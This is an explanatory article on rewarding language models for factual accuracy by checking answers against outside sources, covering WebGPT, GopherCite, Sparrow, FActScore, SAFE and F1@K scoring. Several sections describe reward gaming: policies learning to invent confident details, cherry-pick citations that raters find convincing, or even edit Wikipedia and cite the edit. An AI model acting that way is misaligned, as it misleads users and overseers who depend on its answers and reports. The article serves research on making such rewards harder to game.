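# Checking facts against outside sources when rewarding language models

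## Why should a reward depend on looking things up?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution shaped by training. Most of that training is predicting existing text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. It learns whatever raises the reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

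Factual accuracy is harder to reward than clarity, politeness or relevance, because a grader often cannot judge it just by reading the answer. For example, a grader who doesn't already know that a bridge opened in 1934 won't notice that an answer wrongly says 1931. Language models often make plausible statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. Several groups have therefore proposed that the grader, whether a person, a model or a program, should consult the web or other documents before giving a score.

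### How a reward changes a model

In each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the grader scores every answer. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the better answers become slightly more probable and the worse ones slightly less. This repeats with a new batch at every step, so the number of answers grows quickly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 16 prompts per step and typically trained for 2,000 steps, which comes to about 256,000 answers to score.

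People cannot read at that pace, so human preference training uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers instead. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns from those choices to predict how good people will find an answer. Its predictions serve as the reward. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's arrival in language models to 2022. A common shortcut is to replace the reward model with a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to rate answers. Either way, the reward can reflect only what somebody noticed. If raters never checked a date, their preferences reflect only what they happened to remember about it.

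Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to the same prompt $x$, and it lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

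Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model (usually the starting model), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may stray from the reference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the choice of pairs determines what the policy learns. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) chose pairs to teach accuracy. They sampled ten answers per prompt and paired the two with the widest gap in factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. They also required the two answers to be within about a tenth of each other in length, because accurate answers tend to be shorter and the policy would otherwise have learned to be brief.

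This kind of DPO is offline training, which uses answers collected and scored beforehand. Online training scores the policy's new answers as it learns. The difference matters for facts because a policy develops new kinds of error during training, and a stored set of answers doesn't change to reflect them. The stored answers also contain mistakes, and Chen and colleagues at Washington blame the modest gains of their offline runs partly on factual errors that remained in the preferred answers.

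For online training, both groups used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A raw score means little alone, since a 7 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. For $n$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}[r(x, y_1), \ldots, r(x, y_n)]}{\text{std}[r(x, y_1), \ldots, r(x, y_n)]}$$

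where $r$ is the reward and std is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and answers with a negative one less. (The Meta group used a variant that subtracts the mean and leaves out the division.)

The last ingredient is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training then maximises the expected value of

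$$r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{ref})$$

so that a policy cannot wander off into strange text just because the grader happens to score it well. The penalty gives no direct protection against falsehood, though. If the starting model gives "1931" and "1934" about the same probability, then shifting towards either date costs about the same. Only the reward can separate them.

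### What a judge without sources rewards

Suppose a user asks when the lighthouse at Harrow Point, an invented place, was first lit, and the records give 1868. One answer reads: "The lighthouse was first lit on 3 October 1871, after a spring gale drove three herring boats onto the reef, and its original lamp stayed in service until 1954." Another reads: "It was first lit in 1868. I don't know the exact day." A judge without sources can't tell from the text that 1871 is wrong. If the judge scores for general quality, it will prefer the first answer, which is specific, confident and interesting, to the second, which is thin and admits a gap. Training on that score makes the model more likely to invent precise details the next time it lacks the facts.

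Chen and colleagues at Washington tested a judge of this kind by training Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, with GRPO and a language model that rated the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10. To measure hallucination in long answers, they had GPT-4.1 split each answer into single claims and a smaller model compare each claim with retrieved passages about the subject. They defined the hallucination rate as one minus factual precision. After training, it rose from 76.2% to 80.4% on biographies and from 47.6% to 50.3% on a set of questions that leans towards little-known people, places and topics. The average rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and for the smaller Qwen3-4B from 66.2% to 68.1%.

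These rises are two to four points and come from one paper. The measure also counts a claim as an error when the passages don't support it, so some of the "hallucinations" are probably true but obscure details. On short questions, where the model could say "I don't know", the same training slightly lowered the share of wrong answers, from 60.6% to 58.4% for the larger model and from 68.7% to 67.2% for the smaller. Together, these results suggest that a judge without sources does very little to reduce errors, and that long answers, which have room for details nobody checks, can get somewhat worse. The weakness seems to lie in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself, because the same algorithm and starting model cut the hallucination rate in long answers by well over a third when the reward was a pass-or-fail check against web pages.

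One example from the same paper suggests why. The judge scored two answers to the same instruction, the first containing a factual error and the second entirely correct. It gave the flawed answer a lower score, but correcting the error raised that score by only 0.1, which is a hundredth of the range if the figure is on the judge's 0-to-10 scale. The researchers conclude that the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage than to accuracy.

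Some invented scores show what a gap of 0.1 does inside GRPO. Say the policy writes four answers to the lighthouse question:

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, right date | 8.1 | +1.06 |
| Detailed, wrong date | 8.0 | +0.94 |
| Short, right date | 6.5 | −0.94 |
| Short, wrong date | 6.4 | −1.06 |

The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation about 0.80. Training pushes the detailed falsehood up almost as hard as the detailed truth, and it pushes the short true answer down. The judge ranked right above wrong in both pairs, and it hardly helped. (Had all four answers been identical except for the date, dividing by the standard deviation would have stretched the 0.1 into a clear signal. Real samples differ in length, structure and tone, and those differences swamp it.)

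### Reasoning models, and how often current models err

The Meta study is a second piece of evidence, now mostly of historical interest. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and they owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result. Chen and colleagues compared two such models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. An automatic checker looked up each claim with Google Search.

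| Model | Type | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | non-reasoning | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | non-reasoning | 51.4 | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B | reasoning | 38.3 | 27.3 |

QwQ made more errors but also gave more supported detail, while R1 gave less detail and was less precise. The authors hypothesize that training aimed at mathematics and code had neglected facts. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the finished models in each of the two pairs could differ in many other ways.

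The study also measured helpfulness by having GPT-4o compare how well the answers followed the instruction. GPT-4o preferred QwQ to Qwen 2.5 in 68.0% of comparisons, and R1 to V3 in 55.0%. On the hardest set, where QwQ's precision fell from 22.6% to 13.9% with almost no change in the number of supported claims, GPT-4o still preferred QwQ about three times in four. It had not been asked to check facts, so it did not fail at its task. But a reward for general quality is the same type of judgement, and here it would have favoured the less accurate model.

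The pattern of 2025 did not always hold. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the share of incorrect claims in answers to real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. The share was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, less than half the 9.6% for its non-reasoning counterpart, gpt-5-main. It was 12.7% for the older reasoning model o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. These are a developer's figures about its own products, and they can't be compared with the table above because the models could browse the web.

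Models in 2026 know much more than earlier ones but still state falsehoods. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests recall on difficult questions in law, health, software and other fields. Under the scoring rule published at the test's launch, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model. It answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that knows very little could still do well on this measure by declining to answer when it doesn't know. The test also leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 22% is not an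 error rate for everyday use.

These numbers suggest that even a strong judge should look things up, because a model that answers a fifth of hard questions wrongly from memory would be a doubtful authority on those questions. A stronger judge will surely catch more errors, and its blind spots could be smaller than its own error rate implies, since spotting a wrong date may be easier than recalling the right one. But the judge and the policy have usually learned from much the same text, so they probably share some errors. For example, if both have learned that the lighthouse opened in 1871 when it didn't, the judge will reward the policy for giving that date.

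### Who does the searching?

Search enters the training and testing of language models in several places, and it is easy to take one for another.

Jin and colleagues trained a model to search while answering questions. The model writes a query whenever it needs information, receives the results as added text, continues reasoning, and may search again before it gives its final answer. The training update excludes the retrieved text, so the model learns only from the text it wrote itself. The reward depends on whether the final answer exactly matches a correct answer stored with the question, so grading involves no search.

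Letting a model search while it answers helps its users, but it does not determine how to score the answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models on one set of questions from memory and on another with a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right from memory and 83.8% with search, while GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%. Because the two sets contain different questions, the gaps do not measure how much search helps. Even with search, though, the models got many answers wrong, so assigning rewards still requires a way to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

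A grader can instead compare the answer with a stored correct one. The crudest way is to require an exact match. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, which are graded more finely, people write down the essential facts in advance, and an automated judge checks that a response covers them and contradicts none of them. One response to a picture of a mural failed because it placed the artist's signature inside the painting, while the list placed the name below it. This kind of grading is easy to run and repeatable, but someone has to prepare each question, and the stored answer covers only what that person thought to include. For Harrow Point, a stored "1868" would catch the wrong year but would not test the claims about the gale, the herring boats and the lamp.

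Here, the grader searches for evidence before scoring what the policy has written. If the policy gives the wrong year for the lighthouse, the grader searches, finds 1868, and lowers the reward. It needs no prepared answer, so it can in principle handle open questions and claims that nobody foresaw, provided that a source exists and the search finds it. The policy receives only a number, not the documents, and may well answer without searching once training is over. A program, an AI rater or a human rater can do the searching, and the simplest case is a person with a web browser.

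## How do human raters check an answer against sources?

The groups that first built systems for raters to check answers against sources mostly had the model do the searching. The model provides evidence with its answer, and the rater judges whether the evidence supports the answer. Alternatively, the rater can receive only the answer and look up its claims herself.

The two designs require different work from raters. If the model quotes a web page giving 1868 for the Harrow Point lighthouse, the rater only has to compare two numbers. Without a quoted source, she must find a page, decide whether to trust it, and then do the same for the claims about the gale, the herring boats and the lamp. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had the model supply the evidence because they considered independent research by raters difficult and subjective. They argued that judging an arbitrary claim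 often takes expertise, even with a search engine. It is easier to write rules for judging whether a passage supports a claim, so raters agree more often and the researchers need fewer ratings.

### WebGPT

WebGPT (2021) was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the text at its current place on the page, the passages it had quoted and the number of actions it had left. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, or quoting a passage. Quoting a passage stored it with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit (100 actions in the evaluations), it wrote an answer from the question and its stored quotations.

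GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so contractors first answered about 6,200 questions using a graphical version of the browser, and the model learned to imitate them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, spending roughly ten minutes on each pair.

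In these comparisons, the rater read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked every claim for relevance and support. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The rater then compared the two answers on several scales and gave an overall verdict, in which unsupported information was supposed to count most. OpenAI did not require raters to look beyond the references.

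Training used only the raters' overall verdict. For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole procedure only 10% of the time, and otherwise everything except that verdict was optional. The researchers tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but this didn't make it significantly more accurate.

The reward model took a question and an answer with its references, and produced a score $r$. The researchers scaled the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ was

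$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. A one-point lead thus means that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

OpenAI used this score for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers (64 for the largest model) and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. Raters preferred the answers chosen from 64 to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. The best WebGPT policy was therefore trained only by imitation, and raters' judgements were used to select among its answers. These results show that such judgements carry a useful signal, but they reveal less about what a policy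 learns when it trains against that signal for a long time.

Raters judged this model's answers more useful overall than the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and rated the two about equal on factual accuracy. The model did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Nakano and colleagues suspected that the model did less well there because it had seen few trick questions in ELI5. It sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and in one case it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

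### Verbatim quotes and separate ratings

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), tied answers more closely to their evidence. GopherCite builds on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question to Google Search, gave the model long passages from the resulting pages, and had it write an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. As the model wrote the quotation, the software could restrict it to text that appeared word for word in the source. This restriction prevented the model from inventing a quotation, though the quotation could still be irrelevant or misleading.

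Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation, and judged whether each answer was "plausible" and "supported" before choosing the better one. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if its quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters were to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false or needed more information. The instructions warned that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be deliberate lies. They also told raters not to use Google or other outside tools and, for quotations from Wikipedia, to assume that Wikipedia is always right.

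Menick and colleagues took care over who did the rating. They kept only people who agreed with the researchers' own judgements at least 85% of the time, and just 24 of the first 100 candidates passed. The final pool had 113 raters. One test shows that such raters really did read the evidence. The researchers took the reference answers to 115 factual questions from a public dataset and changed only the passage shown beside them:

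| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Judged plausible and supported (%) |
|---|---|
| Paragraph chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5 |
| Closest-matching sentence in the article | 51.3 |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1 |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5 |

The reward model learned from about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. It predicted which answer a rater would prefer and whether a rater would find an answer both plausible and supported. Like the raters, it received the quotation without the rest of the page, so it could not detect whether the next paragraph contradicted the quoted sentence.

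When this reward model reranked candidate answers, much as in WebGPT's rejection sampling, raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on the factual questions and 67% on a set from ELI5. Without reranking, reinforcement learning raised the rate for single answers from 50.4% to 60.9% on the factual questions and from 36.4% to 46.3% on ELI5. With 90% intervals of about seven points either way, neither gain is very certain on its own, but both rates went up. The researchers also had the system say "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the rates rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on ELI5.

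DeepMind later used the same ratings for Sparrow, a conversational system, where many replies need no evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether the AI should search the internet before showing them any replies. Raters then judged four candidate replies, two of which came with a fragment of a web page. For each reply with evidence, they rated whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For the other two, they said whether facts quoted from the internet could support the reply. Finally, they picked the best of the four, and from these choices the reward model learned both to recognize a good answer and to judge when it should include evidence.

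Raters found 78% of Sparrow's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported after reinforcement learning, with the reward model choosing among eight candidates. The figure was 61% for the starting model, prompted to search every time. Reinforcement learning may have contributed little to the improvement, since choosing among eight answers from a model trained only by imitation already gave 76%. The system's decision whether to show evidence matched the raters' view about 90% of the time.

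WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow introduced checking against sources into the training of language models from human preferences, though Nakano and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Metzler and colleagues with suggesting that references could help people judge accuracy. All three models are far weaker than current ones, so their percentages matter little now, but their rating scheme has lasted better. Later automatic checkers, such as the one Chen and colleagues at Washington used to measure hallucination, also split an answer into claims and check whether a passage supports each one. The big change is in who picks the passage, since the three earlier systems all let the policy choose the evidence that its own judge would read.

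### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues measured how far apart "supported" and "true" can be. They collected GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA and had people rate them in two ways. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation found 59.3% plausible and supported. Raters who saw the answer alone, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, found only 22.4% truthful. So at least 37% of all the answers passed the support test without being truthful, which is more than six in ten of those that passed. (TruthfulQA consists of traps, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower.)

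Some of these failures involve slogans and fiction. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't true but ticked "supported" anyway because their training examples hadn't covered slogans and fiction. Better instructions would probably fix much of this problem.

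Other failures would remain even with better instructions. Hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to quote for the right answer. GopherCite did answer correctly that people use all of their brain, because someone had written an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Some true claims cannot be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues point out that supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require listing the occupations of every president. A rater following the rules must mark such a claim unsupported, which penalises a true answer.

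The source may also be wrong. Suppose a tourist leaflet says that the Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. If the model quotes the leaflet and its answer matches the quotation, a rater with no other source has no grounds to object. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved sources would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list covers every subject. Glaese and colleagues saw a related problem when people tried to make Sparrow break its rules. Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial advice it was not supposed to give, and sometimes even stereotypes, since the system did not block web forums.

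Selective citation is harder still to detect, because every quotation may be accurate. If nine pages give 1868 and only the leaflet gives 1871, a model that cites only the leaflet shows the rater real evidence but leaves out the nine pages that contradict it. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, and expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

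To illustrate how strong this incentive can be, suppose that one browsing attempt in twenty finds the leaflet, and that the reward model gives its highest score to the leaflet's vivid account of the gale. A user who receives one random attempt sees the wrong date 5% of the time. If the reward model instead selects the best of 64 attempts, the user sees the wrong date whenever at least one attempt found the leaflet, which has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect more slowly, by making the policy more likely to look for such pages.

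WebGPT gave some early signs of this. The OpenAI researchers took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The believing questions tended to get more inaccurate answers. The researchers called this result suggestive, since they had only 60 questions, and found no clear evidence that the wording changed how often the model endorsed the false belief outright. They also warned that a model able to fill in web forms could cheat more directly by editing Wikipedia and then citing its own edit. If a model happened to do this, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so more often. They rated the risk from WebGPT as very low because its browser could only send searches and follow links.

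Both groups proposed debate as the main remedy. A second model would search for evidence against the answer, and the rater would see both sides. At Harrow Point, the opponent would quote the records that give 1868. Debate might even help with the claim about presidents, because it would stand if the opponent found no counterexample. Menick and colleagues also wanted models to combine several quotations with an explicit argument, and Nakano and colleagues suggested training on questions chosen to cause failures. None of the three systems included debate, and Glaese and colleagues called the early evidence on simple forms of such help mixed.

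### Do citations sway raters who don't check them?

Everything so far assumes that the rater reads the evidence. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust when people are free to ignore them. Participants received answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random, and reported how much they trusted the answers. The researchers also recorded whether participants checked the citations. Citations raised trust significantly, even when they were random. Trust was significantly lower when participants checked the citations.

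The result for random citations is worrying because, if raters behave the same way, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favor citations whether or not they support anything, and the policy will learn to add them. The experiment doesn't show that raters do behave this way, because it measured trust rather than preferences between answers, and its participants weren't tasked with judging evidence. The lower trust among those who checked is also hard to interpret. Checking may have exposed poor citations, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

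GopherCite's raters, by contrast, almost never accepted a correct answer paired with a random sentence. They had passed a screening test, could see the quotation on screen, and were asked to say whether it supported the answer. The question they were asked may explain why the two results differ. A person can answer "Do you trust this?" from the look of an answer, but "Does this passage support that claim?" is difficult to answer without reading the passage. Asking the second question protects the reward only if the rater's answer to it counts in training. WebGPT trained on the overall verdict alone, which the mere presence of references could still have influenced.

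Glaese and colleagues seem to have worried about this too. They compared each version of Sparrow with two baselines at once, one that always showed evidence and one that never did, so that raters couldn't choose an answer just because it had evidence or lacked it. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on it too much.

### Letting the rater search

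If the policy can choose evidence that favors its answer, the obvious response is to let the rater check other sources. OpenAI and DeepMind did this on a small scale when evaluating their finished systems.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers rarely include citations, so the researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions. The new instructions asked raters to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them, and warned that answers might contain subtly incorrect or fabricated information. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers still put more weight on the 56% result against the demonstrators, partly because accuracy is hard to assess without references. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle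 hallucinations.

In the Sparrow paper, some of the authors fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that showed no evidence. They checked each claim against general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring any evidence Sparrow had supplied. They judged Sparrow's answers true or mostly true around 80% of the time and saw some evidence that searching had made Sparrow more accurate. People asked ordinary factual questions in these conversations, and the authors add that anyone trying to get Sparrow to make an error would not find it hard.

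Neither exercise shows whether a rater who searches catches more errors than one who only reads the model's evidence. Testing this would require giving both kinds of rater the same answers and comparing their verdicts with the truth.

In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Soren Dunn tried to make checking procedures fail. He was a summer research fellow at the University of Chicago, responding to a public request for such research from Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead researchers. Dunn drew the procedures from guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, Wikipedia's guidelines and interviews with librarians. He wanted above all to avoid false acceptance, where a wrong claim passes the check, so he wrote false claims designed to pass. He applied the procedures himself instead of using a sample of raters, and counted a source as support whenever someone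 could reasonably read it that way. He reported no error rates, so his study can show that a procedure may fail, but not how often it would.

He tried four versions, each stricter than the last:

1. The model cites one reputable source.
2. The model cites one source that meets a higher standard of reputability.
3. The model cites several reputable sources.
4. The model cites several reputable sources, and the evaluator finds one more.

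All four versions failed on at least one of Dunn's examples. The strictest failed on the claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition", meaning paranormal knowledge of future events. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a reference dictionary, a CBC news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. These were also among the top results when he searched for the word. He suspected that believers use the term more than sceptics do, so that a search for it mostly returns what believers have written.

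This weakens the case for letting raters search, because a rater who searches for the model's own words may find mostly the same pages the model chose from. Searching for the opposite claim or the broader subject would work better, though Dunn did not test that.

Dunn still recommends the fourth procedure, in which models cite several reliable sources and evaluators check them against another reliable source of their own. This is sensible for ordinary errors. If the model cites only the leaflet for 1871, a single search for the lighthouse's history will probably bring up the records. The procedure helps less when respectable sources repeat the same mistake, and Dunn admits that he does not know how to evaluate false claims with that much mainstream support.

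## How does an automatic checker turn an answer into a score?

Human raters are too slow to check every answer in a training run, so automatic checkers do it instead. Like a careful rater, most of them list the claims in an answer, look up each one, and count how many the evidence supports. The score depends heavily on what goes on the list.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks about the history of the lighthouse at Harrow Point, and the policy replies:

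The lighthouse at Harrow Point was first lit in 1871. It was built of granite after a gale drove three herring boats onto the reef. Its first keeper was Thomas Vane, and its original lamp stayed in service until 1954.

The checker is usually a language model with a search tool, and it gets a separate prompt for each step. It first splits the answer into claims. The second sentence contains two, one about the building material and one about the gale. Splitting is useful because a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

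Each claim must then make sense on its own. "Its first keeper was Thomas Vane" is a poor search query because it leaves out what Vane kept, so the checker rewrites it as "The first keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse was Thomas Vane."

Some material has to go. No evidence could settle whether the tower stands like a candle at the edge of the world. The remark about herring is true and easy to check, but it has nothing to do with the question. Five claims remain, and the checker searches for each one and compares it with the results:

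| Claim about the Harrow Point lighthouse | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It was first lit in 1871 | Harbour records give 1868 | Contradicted |
| It was built of granite | A coastal survey describes a granite tower | Supported |
| It was built after a gale drove three herring boats onto the reef | No page mentions the boats | Unsettled |
| Its first keeper was Thomas Vane | A staff register lists him | Supported |
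| Its original lamp stayed in service until 1954 | A museum page gives the same year | Supported |

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

The last step turns the verdicts into a number. If $A$ is the list of claims and $S$ is how many of them the evidence supports, factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}$$

which gives 3/5, or 0.6, for the lighthouse. The wrong date and the unproved gale cost exactly the same.

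Precision takes no account of how much an answer says. A policy that replies only "It was first lit in 1868" gets a perfect 1. A common remedy is to set a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as enough, and to measure recall against it:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

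The score is zero if the evidence supports nothing in the answer. With $K = 4$, the lighthouse answer has a recall of 3/4 and an F1@4 of about 0.67. The table compares this answer with two alternatives.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall at 4 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five claims above | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| "It was first lit in 1868" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
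| The five claims plus the herring remark | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The one-line reply ranks first on precision alone but last on F1@4. If the checker doesn't drop the herring remark, the score rises from 0.67 to 0.80, so deciding what to drop matters nearly as much as judging what is left.

$R_K$ is recall only in a loose sense, because real recall would require a list of everything a good answer should contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. $R_K$ can't detect this omission, because any other supported claim counts just as much.

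The choice of $K$ is also somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it separately for each set of prompts, using the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested. This was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary user conversations. An answer with the median number of claims therefore reaches full recall only if the evidence supports all of them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims, which is a lower bar. Both papers use the same $K$ for every question in a set, regardless of how many facts the question needs.

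Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 out of 100, while a later version averaged under nine sentences and scored 43.5. Chen and colleagues at Meta chose to report the number of supported claims alongside precision instead of normalising by $K$.

### FActScore and the single encyclopedia

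The checkers that supply rewards today derive from three evaluation tools built in 2023 and 2024 to compare finished models. The first, FActScore, checked only short biographies against Wikipedia. Its score was plain precision, averaged over the prompts that a model did not decline to answer.

Min and colleagues checked only whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. This makes the task manageable, but it assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for medical advice checked against the whole web. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

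To obtain reference labels, the researchers paid freelancers to split biographies of 183 people into claims, with a first draft from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Other freelancers marked each claim as irrelevant, supported or not supported by English Wikipedia. At about $4 per biography this was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model receives a claim and judges it true or false. They ran ChatGPT in this role twice, once from memory and once with passages retrieved from Wikipedia:

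| Model that wrote the biographies | Precision from human labels (%) | ChatGPT's estimate from memory (%) | ChatGPT's estimate with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

When ChatGPT judged the claims from memory, it gave InstructGPT almost double the correct score and rated its own biographies the highest of the three. Letting it consult passages removed most of the error. These models are long obsolete, and a current judge would know far more about the people in question, but the comparison isolates the benefit of looking things up unusually well because the judge and the claims were the same both times.

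Min and colleagues report that their best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score. That figure describes averages over many biographies, so it doesn't show that a checker is accurate enough to use as a reward. A checker that passes ten false claims and fails ten true ones gets the average exactly right, but in training each answer receives its own score, so the policy learns from all twenty mistakes. The version with the best averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies relied on a small open model, although ChatGPT was better at judging single claims. Most of ChatGPT's errors were false acceptances, which are more dangerous in a reward than false rejections because training makes the accepted falsehoods more likely.

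### SAFE and the crowd workers

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Before searching, SAFE rewrites claims that contain vague references so that they stand alone, and checks whether each claim is relevant. The paper also introduced F1@K.

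To test SAFE's accuracy, Wei and colleagues ran it on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies and compared its verdicts with the freelancers' labels. The verdicts matched the labels for 72% of the claims. The researchers then worked out the right answers for a random sample of 100 disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE also cost much less than the freelancers, but these results don't prove that it checks facts better than people do.

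The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the freelancers judged claims against a given Wikipedia page, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements searched the web. Suppose a biography says that an actor gives money to charity, and a newspaper reports this but his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. The freelancer correctly follows her instructions and marks the claim unsupported. SAFE finds the newspaper article and marks the claim supported. The researchers find the article too, so they count the freelancer's answer as wrong.

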